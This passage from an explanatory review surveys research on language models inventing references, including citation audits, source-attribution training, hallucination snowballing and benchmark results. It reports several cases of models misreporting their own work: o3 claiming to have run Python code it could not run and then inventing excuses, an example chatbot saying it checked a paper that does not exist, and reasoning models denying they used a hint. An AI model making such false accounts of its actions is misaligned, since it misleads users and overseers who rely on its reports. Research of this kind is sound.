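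The researchers saw the strongest effect when they amplified the title neurons instead of switching them off. When they quadrupled the neurons' activity, correct titles fell to 4.7%. But correct author lists also fell to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, so the change may have damaged the model's recall in general. They compared switching off these neurons with switching off random ones, but did not run a similar comparison for amplification.

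### Asking for a verdict

Xu and colleagues tested whether their 13 models could recognise invalid references. They gave the models 100 references from published papers, one at a time, of which half were real and half were invalid. The models had to decide whether each entry matched a real publication, with accurate title, authors, year and venue. Even with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, they averaged 38% correct, below the 50% expected from guessing.

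The table compares these verdicts with the stability of the same models' own references.

| Model | Stability of real references | Stability of invented references | Real entries accepted, of 50 | Invalid entries rejected, of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 6 | 50 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 8 | 28 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 16 | 19 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.07 | 20 | 12 | 32% |
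| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 12 | 15 | 27% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 15.6 | 22.5 | 38% |

GPT-5's real references recurred far more often than its invented ones, but its judgements of whether a reference was real were less than 50% accurate. ERNIE was the only model above 50%, and it did so by rejecting nearly every reference as invented.

Excessive caution can't explain the low average. A model that rejected entries at random would still average 50%, because it would gain as many points on the invalid entries as it lost on the real ones. If every wrong answer was a wrong verdict, the models accepted 55% of the invalid entries but only 31% of the real ones. This suggests that something about the entries led to the wrong verdicts.

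The choice of entries may have hurt the models' performance. The entries came from references that people had checked by hand, most of which Xu and colleagues' software had failed to match, so the real ones were probably hard to find. Some of the invalid references in the audit were real papers with badly wrong titles, which a model could easily mistake for correct ones. The models might do better on a more ordinary reference list.

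The search setting may also have made less difference than it seems. Xu and colleagues used the models through an outside platform and caution that its settings don't reproduce each company's full search and reasoning systems. The models may have judged some entries without searching.

The problem was milder in a second benchmark, *CiteAudit* (2026), but commercial and open models still often struggled to catch invented references without also rejecting genuine ones. A system that divided the work into steps, including a search of scholarly sources before the final judgment, struck a better balance. This suggests that models check references better when a fixed procedure makes them look each one up.

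Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4 an easier task in 2023 than the newer models were given, which helps explain why it did so much better on a direct question. GPT-4 judged titles it had produced itself, and the researchers sampled ten answers to each question. They also measured its performance by AUC, which reflects only whether real titles tend to score higher than invented ones, so a model can do well even if it says "yes" far too often. Someone who asks once and gets a "yes" can't see how often the model also says "yes" to invented titles.

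The experiments suggest that models often contain information that separates real references from invented ones, but that a single yes-or-no question is an unreliable way to extract it. Asking the model in several new conversations who wrote the paper, then comparing its answers, should work better, at least for well-known papers. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that looking the reference up in a publication index is more accurate still.

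The indirect test has to use new conversations. In the original chat, the invented reference and its authors are already in the context, so the model can copy the names and give the same answer every time.

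## Experiments on asking for sources after the answer

A user who doubts an answer is more likely to ask "What is your source for that?" in the same chat than to open several new ones to test a reference. Suppose a chatbot without web search guesses that a few houseplants remove about 25% of the solvents in office air. When the user asks for a source, it cites a paper that doesn't exist, "Foliage density and volatile compounds in open-plan offices" by Hartmann and Osei, 2019. When she asks whether it consulted that paper, it replies that it checked the results before answering, although it checked nothing.

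She may be asking where the figure came from, or she may want any publication that supports it. Either way, the model has to identify a document from a claim, which it often can't do from memory.

### Facts without their sources

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for recording which document the text came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra training could teach a model to identify the source. They further trained TinyLlama, a very small open model, on 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document carried an identifying code built from surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers then taught the model to answer questions about half of the documents and give the code as its source, and tested it on the other half.

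When the code appeared once, at the end of each document, the model could rarely name the right document for a fact. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that it had learned to connect the code with the document as a whole rather than with the individual facts in it. When the code followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. Most real documents give their title once, as the documents in the first version did with the code.

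Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from artificial biographies to real text. They asked GPT-4.1 questions based on scientific papers, with no web search. Its answers averaged 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations named the paper that the question came from. Both numbers need some caution, because GPT-4.1 rated its own answers and a different paper could have supported the same answer. Still, the score of zero suggests that the model can store much of a paper's content without being able to retrieve the title from it.

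The same researchers ran a more controlled test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on fictional documents that it couldn't have seen before, then checked how often it picked the right title from different kinds of evidence.

| What the model had to match to a title | Trained with the title after each passage | Same training, more repetitions | Trained to link individual facts to titles |
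|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and its correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

The bottom row shows how well the model could cite sources from memory after answering. With ordinary exposure to the titles, it found the source of its own answer about one time in thirteen. Repetition made it much better at recognising a complete document but did not help it find the source of an answer. This is further evidence against Kalai and Vempala's view that references should be an easy case.

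The right-hand column shows that a model can learn to source its answers. For that version, the researchers generated questions and answers that restated each fact in several ways and tied it to the title. This made the training text about seven times as long. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the model was also restricted to titles in the collection, so it could pick the wrong document but not invent one.

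Some claims are easier to cite correctly. GPT-4.1's citations were right 23% of the time on questions drawn from Wikipedia, where an article's title is usually the name of its subject. Models probably also cite famous findings more accurately, because people who repeat them often name the authors in the same sentence. The houseplant figure has neither advantage. The model may have learned the general idea from hundreds of web pages that it can't name, but it can still write a title that fits the claim.

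### Staying consistent with the first answer

Once the 25% figure is in the conversation, a paper reporting that plants make no measurable difference would be an odd continuation of "My source for this is". The model might therefore fail to cite a real paper that it could have recalled if asked a neutral question.

The main evidence for this kind of effect comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always began with "Yes" or "No", before any working-out, and were often wrong. They then backed up the wrong answer with a false claim. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, for instance, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The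 product is 9685.)

Zhang and colleagues showed each false claim to the model that had made it, this time in a new session. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The researchers describe a process they call snowballing, in which an early mistake leads a model into further mistakes that it would not otherwise make.

Every claim in this second stage was false, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. A tendency to answer "no" is unlikely to explain GPT-4's result, because GPT-4 had wrongly answered "yes" to more than half of the original questions about senators and flights.

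The senator questions come closest to a request for a source. When asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale. In a separate session, it correctly said that Hale had attended Bowdoin College. Hale was a real senator from New Hampshire but doesn't support the claim, so the error resembles citing a real source that doesn't support a statement. Zhang and colleagues didn't test references, so snowballing in citations is a plausible inference rather than a finding.

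The researchers also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Both models then got every senator question right and made far fewer errors on the other two kinds. Reasoning modes now do something similar by default, which should make a wrong first answer rarer. Step-by-step reasoning helps less once the wrong answer is in the chat. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors snowballed, because a mistake in one step led to mistakes in later steps.

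*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between stretches of text. A false premise, or a wrong answer repeated in the conversation, strengthens the association with the false output. On this account, each further question about Hartmann and Osei makes it harder for the chatbot to abandon the paper. The account also fits the results of Fan and colleagues, who found more errors in the later turns of longer conversations.

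Earlier text in a conversation doesn't always influence a model's answer equally. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models statements that contradicted what the models had memorised, such as a false capital for a country. Models tended to rely on memory over the supplied text more when they were larger or the subject was better known. But changing only the wording of the question could change how often a model relied on memory by up to 80 percentage points. The experimenters supplied the statements, so the results may not apply to statements that a model wrote itself. Still, the results suggest that "What is your source for that?" and "Is that actually true?" could get quite different replies about the same figure.

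### Explanations that don't match the computation

A user who asks where a figure came from is asking the model to describe its own processing. Models produce such descriptions easily, but experiments on other tasks show that the descriptions can be wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles unfamiliar names, also studied how it adds. When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku combined two parallel calculations, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text about arithmetic. Asking a chatbot for the source of an answer it has already given has the same form.

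Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what decided its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude multiple-choice questions and biased the prompts, for example by making (A) the correct option in every worked example. The bias lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option without mentioning the bias.

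Reasoning models still have this problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which these models used a hint in the question and then explicitly denied having seen one.

Researchers dispute how much these omissions prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. The objection is fair, because an incomplete account may still describe steps that mattered. It applies less to citations, where the usual problem is that the chatbot names a paper that played no part in the answer, rather than leaving something out. In the houseplant case, the paper could not have played a part because it did not exist.

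None of these experiments concerned references. They show that we can't safely assume an answer came from the source a chatbot cites for it, but they don't show how often that assumption is wrong.

### Reasoning that is missing from the next turn

In the houseplant chat, the user's last question was whether the model had consulted the paper. If it was a reasoning model, its reasoning may have included a remark that 25% was only a rough guess. If the software drops that reasoning before the next turn, the model's input contains the confident sentence but no record of how it was produced.

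Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, suspected this cause when it tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in 2025. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* reports that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it presented a large number as prime and said that it had tested the number in Python. When the tester pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake, then said that it could no longer recover the real prime because it had closed the Python session.

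OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't write hidden reasoning. Transluce suggests that o3 made up plausible answers when asked about earlier reasoning it could no longer see. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't compare the same model with and without its earlier reasoning. Training that rewards correct final answers could also have contributed, and snowballing would explain the excuses equally well.

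What a model keeps between turns depends on the product. In 2025, OpenAI's developer guide showed a conversation in which messages carried over between turns but reasoning did not. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, keeps earlier reasoning in context by default, whereas previous Claude models dropped it. Both documents cover developer interfaces, and consumer apps can manage context differently. A router may also send the follow-up to a different model variant from the one that wrote the first answer.

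Keeping the reasoning would help establish whether the chatbot checked anything, but it would help much less with the request for a source. If the model produced the 25% figure from its weights, its reasoning contains no source either, unless it happened to recall one.

The Transluce tests looked at models' claims about actions they hadn't taken, such as running code. "I checked the paper" is the same kind of claim, so the finding applies fairly directly to the end of the houseplant chat. No one has tested whether missing reasoning also leads models to invent more papers.

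### How the wording of a request changes the references

Asking for references also changes what a model writes. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), one of the largest audits so far, collected 69,557 citations from ten models without web search and used software to compare each one with three scholarly databases. By its main measure, the share of citations that were hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

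When the prompt asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the citations failed the check, compared with 55.0% when it asked for the most important papers on the same topics. All ten models did worse on recent work. Naser attributes this to the training data, which contain fewer mentions of new papers and none of papers that appeared after the training cutoff.

Both of those rates are well above the audit's overall average of about 42%, probably because the audit also includes a task in which the models chose five papers from a list Naser supplied. His design implies about 600 such prompts per model, or roughly 3,000 citations if a model followed the instructions. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 citations altogether, so most of them may have come from the lists. It could have got most of the others wrong and still had the lowest rate, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model recalls references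 best.

The matching rule, by contrast, inflated the hallucination rates. Naser's software counted a citation as hallucinated if it scored below 80 out of 100 for similarity to a real record. Of the citations that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and in a sample of 75 citations from that range, 71 were real. With the limit at 65, hallucination rates across models fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Most of the failed citations were therefore corrupted, or correct but poorly matched, and only 6% bore no detectable resemblance to a real publication.

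Naser also reports that the models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any. The instructions for those responses told the models not to cite specific papers or authors, so the result shows that models can follow such an instruction. Naser concludes that asking for citations induces the hallucinated ones and that models have no built-in tendency to produce them, but the result doesn't show what models do when nobody mentions references.

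The instructions for the main task told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that could recall only three papers had to break one of those rules. Someone who asks "What is your source for that?" makes a similar but milder demand, because the question implies that a source exists.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) varied the demands more systematically. They gave four models 144 questions, many of the form "What evidence supports...?", and asked for a paragraph with references. The models had no search tool. The table shows the share of references that the researchers' software matched to a real publication.

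| Model | Five references | Five from a set period | Eight, covering several approaches | All demands combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The true shares of real references are probably somewhat higher, since a check by hand found a few real papers among the references that the software couldn't match, but the pattern is still clear. A date limit lowered the shares more than any other single demand. The models almost always gave references with years in the right range, but most of those references couldn't be confirmed.

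Claude Sonnet did better with a more demanding request, for eight references across several approaches, than with a request for five. The smaller models, which had fewer papers to draw on, did worse with the longer list. A broad request may make it easier for a model to choose papers it has learned well, whereas a recent date range (all of Zhao and colleagues' ranges ended in 2025) pushes it towards papers it has barely seen.

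Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot write a small sample of 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems made unsupported conceptual claims more often. This suggests that asking for references partly moves errors from the text into the bibliography, where they are easier to check.

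These three studies directly test how wording affects citations, but their prompts all requested references at the outset, rather than sources for an answer the model had already given. The houseplant user asks for a single source for an exact figure, so the model can't choose a better-known topic. By analogy with the date limits, that should be a hard case.

### Searching for a source after the answer

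The order matters less if a search supplies the source. Unlike the chatbot in the houseplant example, which consulted no documents, some systems already write an answer first and then look for evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this post-generation attribution and finds it in 18% of the methods that rely on external evidence.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Two librarians with experience of checking AI citations found hallucinated citations in 41% of outputs when the model cited as it wrote and in 37% when it cited afterwards. The two sets of outputs came from different methods and partly different datasets, so the four-point gap means little. Still, the results are some evidence against the idea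 that citing afterwards is harmful in itself.

Retrieval had a much larger effect. On sentences from scientific papers, the score for correct citations was below 3% without retrieval and 27% to 28% with it, in both orders.

A source found after the answer is written can support a claim without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it. If a model would have named Berlin as Germany's capital anyway and then cites a supporting passage, the citation is correct but not faithful.

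The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. Cohere's template has the model write its answer first without citations and then again with them. The researchers took short cited phrases from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them into other documents and ran the questions again. These phrases alone do not support any claim. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was on a random topic, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

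The 57% that Wallat and colleagues report is the share of planted documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that came from memory. Their summary, that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, therefore overstates the result. The model might have taken the answer from the right document and then also cited the planted one because the words matched. The altered-date test by Abbas and colleagues checks more directly where an answer came from, and it put the share from memory far below 57%. Wallat and colleagues note that they used one model and one dataset, and that they assumed the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

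A correct citation is enough for a user who only wants to know whether plants clean the air, even if the chatbot found it after answering. But the search query will probably contain the 25% figure, so the chatbot will be searching for support for its answer rather than for the best available estimate. If the search turns up a study that contradicts the figure, the chatbot has to withdraw what it just wrote. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 correct itself in this way only occasionally.

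## Audits of references written from memory

Researchers began counting invented references soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In one of the first large audits, in 2023, researchers had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's references and about three-fifths of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

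Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) set a harder task based on systematic reviews, which survey all the studies on a medical question that meet stated criteria. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) the criteria from 11 published reviews on shoulder tendon problems and compared the models' references with those in the reviews. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Bard 91.4%. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so these rates include some references to real papers that got most of these details wrong.

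Most of the references that passed this test were still no use. Of GPT-4's 119 references, 34 failed, 69 passed but weren't among the studies selected for the original review, and 16 matched a selected study. Bard found none of the selected studies.

GPT-4's rate in both audits was well below the 46.8% that Agrawal and colleagues found with different topics and a different rule for counting errors.

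In June 2025, researchers at Deakin University in Australia tested whether a newer model, GPT-4o, did worse on less familiar subjects. It wrote a general and a specialised review on each of three conditions: depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. According to *Study*, a Tech.co news report on the experiment, GPT-4o invented 19.9% of its 176 references, and 45.4% of the 141 real ones contained errors. For binge eating disorder, it invented 11 of 24 references in the specialised review and 6 of 36 in the general one.

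The researchers concluded that the risk is greater for less visible or more specialised topics, but their numbers only loosely support this. Among references to real papers, 41 of 64 were correct for depression and 20 of 34 for body dysmorphic disorder, the least familiar condition. Subtracting these from the totals gives 16 of 43 for binge eating disorder, which was meant to be the middle case. The study also had only one review for each combination of condition and review type, so a single bad text could account for much of a difference.

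### Thirteen models and forty fields

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger audit. They gave 13 models the name of a computer-science field and an example paper, and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. They repeated this across 40 fields, requesting 28,800 references from each model in total. About 9% of the replies were unreadable because they didn't follow the required format, which left 331,809 references.

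Software then looked for each title in DBLP, in Google Scholar and finally on the open web. It accepted a match if the titles were about 90% similar or more, so a long title could differ by a word or two. It found no match for 50.3% of the references.

| Model | References returned, of 28,800 | No match, all requests | No match, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27,973 | 14.2% | 14.7% |
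| GLM-4.5 | 27,835 | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28,800 | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 Max | 28,546 | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 24,955 | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27,925 | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | 28,366 | 50.9% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27,102 | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 27,332 | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 11,090 | 78.6% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28,627 | 80.0% | 80.3% |
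| Phi-4 | 27,164 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 16,094 | 94.9% | 95.3% |

The headline range, from 14.23% to 94.93%, includes requests made with web search on, so the last column is the better measure of references written from memory. Several of the models near the bottom are small, and ByteDance built UI-TARS to operate computer screens. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of 2025, also did far worse than DeepSeek.

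The software's verdicts seem reliable. Xu and colleagues checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand. All the accepted ones were real, and 392 of the rejected ones were correctly rejected. The other eight were mostly sources other than papers, such as websites, or works that the databases index poorly.

The cut-off still affects the rates, because the similarity scores of model-written titles rise gradually, with no clear gap between real and invented ones. The software compares only titles, so the rates leave out most corrupted citations. In the field of digital libraries, the most common accepted title was "Digital Libraries", which would pass with any authors listed.

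The rates also count a title every time it comes up. Real titles recur more often than invented ones, so the invented share is lower than it would be if each title counted once. Combining the rates with the stability scores gives a rough estimate of the invented share among distinct titles in one set of repeated requests. It rises from 51% to about 67% for GPT-5 and from 14% to about 23% for DeepSeek.

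The correction also suggests that DeepSeek's lead didn't come only from repeating a few well-known titles. For every 120 references, DeepSeek gave about 44 different real titles and GPT-5 gave about 29.

### A prompt that left no room to abstain

The prompt stated that the models "MUST provide exactly" the requested number of references, and it prohibited empty lists, explanations and apologies. Every reference had to have authors, a title, a venue and a year, but the models could leave the link and the DOI blank.

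Suppose a model has learned 12 papers on a narrow topic well enough to cite them. If it can stop after those 12, it invents none. If it must list 30, it has to invent 18, a fabrication rate of 60%. Requiring a fixed number of references can therefore raise the fabrication rate without any change in what the model has learned.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of a list and the share of its references that were invented. If the models invented references mostly because they ran out of real papers to cite, lists of 30 should have contained a larger share of inventions than lists of 10. The models evidently didn't list every real paper they could before they started to invent, and they may have mixed real and invented references from the start.

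This doesn't show that the prompt was harmless, because lists of every length came with the same ban on declining. A model would also have gained nothing by disobeying, because a refusal in plain words would have counted as a formatting error, and Xu and colleagues left those out of the rates. The benchmark therefore measures how often a model invents a reference when it has to give one. A chatbot that is free to say "I only know of three papers on this" could do much better with the same weights.

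Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often users get invented references. They point out that people usually want citations while drafting a particular argument. That could make the true rate higher or lower, since the model has fewer papers to choose from.

### Recent years and weak fields

The share of invented references rose steadily with the publication year the model gave, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. This is partly because the models, most of which came out in 2025, had seen few papers from that year.

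However, an invented paper has no real publication date, so the model makes up the year too. If it tends to generate recent years, perhaps because people usually ask for recent literature, then invented papers will cluster in those years even if the model recalls real papers from them fairly well. The figures therefore don't show that 28% of the references will be invented when someone asks for papers from 2000. Zhao and colleagues' experiment set the date range in the prompt, so it is better evidence that recent papers are harder to recall.

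The rate also varied widely between fields. Averaged over the models, it was lowest for computation and language (28.8%), social and information networks (29.3%) and data structures (29.8%), and highest for digital libraries (80.2%), "other computer science" (75.4%) and networking (73.4%).

A model with a low overall rate of invented references could still have a high rate in some fields. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 22% of its references overall but 97.2% of those on digital libraries. DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in "other computer science".

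The example papers probably account for some of these differences. All of Grok's references on artificial intelligence were invalid, and Xu and colleagues found that most combined parts of the examples in the prompt. Copying could also make a model look more accurate. In eight fields, the most common correct title was a narrow, recent-looking paper, such as "Dato: A Task-Based Programming Model for Dataflow Accelerators", rather than a classic. These papers were probably also examples from the prompt, which a model could repeat without remembering anything.

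Such copies can't have changed the rates much, since each of these titles made up only 3% to 6% of the correct references in its field. An obscure example is a more serious problem, because it pushes the model towards papers that were rare in its training data. The average rate was 61% in those eight fields and 48% in the other 32. The causation could also run the other way, because a copied title reaches the top of the list more easily if the models reproduce few classics in that field. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide to which subjects are risky.

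### Why famous papers survive

Xu and colleagues also counted how often the models gave each real title. The famous NeRF paper topped the graphics list, coming up 352 times in about 570 requests. Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded information theory, came up 260 times in its field. Standard textbooks such as *Introduction to Algorithms* topped several other lists.

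A paper's fame makes the model more likely to pick it and helps the model finish the reference. When a user asks for graphics papers, "NeRF" is a likely first word because so many texts on the subject mention it. After "NeRF:", the rest of the title is almost certain, because the training data contain that wording thousands of times and hardly any alternative.

Suppose the right answer is an obscure paper whose title begins "Adaptive sampling for". Hundreds of other titles begin the same way, and the model may have seen some of their endings far more often than the correct one. At each step it can slip into a more common phrase, so it may produce a title that nobody has used. Author names are even harder to get right, because the title doesn't determine them. Niimi's finding that accuracy rises with citation count fits this account.

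An open-ended request hides much of this weakness, because the model can fill the list with papers it has learned well. Someone who asks for the best-known work on a subject will probably get real references, but could have found them in a textbook. A chatbot is most likely to invent a reference when the user needs an obscure paper, and the user then can't easily tell that the reference is wrong.

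Factors other than fame may also matter. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli noticed that the papers their models retrieved were also skewed by geography and towards open-access journals. Developers can collect free articles more easily than paywalled ones, so a model's training data may include more text from free articles.

### Recall and abstention in late 2026

Newer models have overtaken all 13 models in the benchmark, the last of which came out in September 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that shows how much recall has improved since then, although it asks for facts instead of references. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as a test with open answers and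 no tools, so models must rely on parametric memory.

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for abstaining. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same questions, according to *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the original version of the test.

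In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, with 79% correct and a score of 67. Larger models probably account for part of the progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy correlates strongly with size among models with published weights, as one would expect if limited capacity causes many of the errors.

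The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of answers that are false. It is the share of the questions a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{abstained}}$$

The formula doesn't include correct answers, so a model can answer more questions correctly than any other and still have a high rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found this in September, when Claude Fable 5.1 set a record for accuracy on the original questions but still had a high rate. The table lists wrong answers, calculated from the published figures, and includes a hypothetical model that never answers.

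| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 43 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43 | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | New | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | about 57% |
| Never answers | Either | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all ones it now declines, it would still answer 12% wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12 in 21 (about 57%) to 12 in 20 (60%). Very small models can achieve low rates by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, for example, has the third-lowest rate in the new version, at 8%.

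Even so, the rate matters for citations because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it can't give the right one. The leading models differ widely. The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and more than 50% for Fable 5.2. Since the formula leaves out correct answers, the two Gemini models must be wrong on no more than about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

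A company's past record is a poor guide to how often its current models hallucinate. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's best model has the highest accuracy, and Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates.

Kalai and colleagues had complained that most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. This benchmark does, and it counts towards the company's overall index of model intelligence. But accuracy makes up 10% of that index and avoiding hallucinations only 5%.

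Judging by these results, current models probably recall well-known papers better than the models of 2025 did, since a title, an author and a year are short facts. But the percentages don't apply to references, because every field of a reference has to be right, whereas a quiz answer is usually one fact. The company also chose hard questions, and a famous paper may be much easier to recall than the answer to an average question in the test.

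A model can also recall a fact without recalling who published it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 answered questions about scientific papers well but never named the right paper. A model that scores 79% on a factual test could have a similar gap. Better recall of facts may even make invented sources harder to notice, because a correct answer makes its source more believable.

It is also uncertain whether a model that abstains in a quiz will do so when someone asks for references. "I don't know" is a complete answer to a quiz question, but a model that is asked for ten references and can recall only four has to detect the shortfall and stop early. The low rates of the Gemini 4 models show that training can produce a strong tendency to abstain on single facts. A benchmark like Xu and colleagues' could test whether this tendency extends to references if its prompt allowed a short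 or empty list.

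## Comparisons of the same model with search on and off

Researchers can test how search affects citations by giving the same model the same task twice, once with search and once without. This is more direct than comparing separate audits of chatbots that search and chatbots that answer from memory, because those audits also differ in their models, questions and scoring rules. Few researchers have run this test for citations, and their results seem to conflict. In one test, search halved the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5. In another, GPT-5 invented more references with search on than with it off.

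### A judge that reads the cited sources

The most detailed comparison comes from Fan and colleagues, whose HalluHard benchmark contains 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an assault, the defendant said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so the models' training data probably included them.

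A second language model simulates the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

A judge built on GPT-5-mini then extracts individual claims from the answers and the source cited for each. It runs up to five rounds of web searches per claim, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and keeps the roughly 1,500 most relevant words. It checks whether the reference exists and matches the details given, and whether the source fully supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

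Under these strict rules, a claim fails if it cites a real court case with the wrong year or if its source only partly supports it, so a failed claim may still be true. The judge ignores statements without a citation and admissions of uncertainty, so a model can admit without penalty that it has no source.

Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content checks. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content checks, so any single error rate could be off by several points. The difference between search on and search off is more trustworthy because the same judge marked both.

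### Results by subject

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations and graded at most five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions, but for these the judge looked for non-existent packages and functions instead of checking citations. The table gives the percentage of claims that were hallucinated or, for programming, the percentage of answers with at least one non-existent package or function. GPT-5.2 ran in reasoning mode with search on and off.

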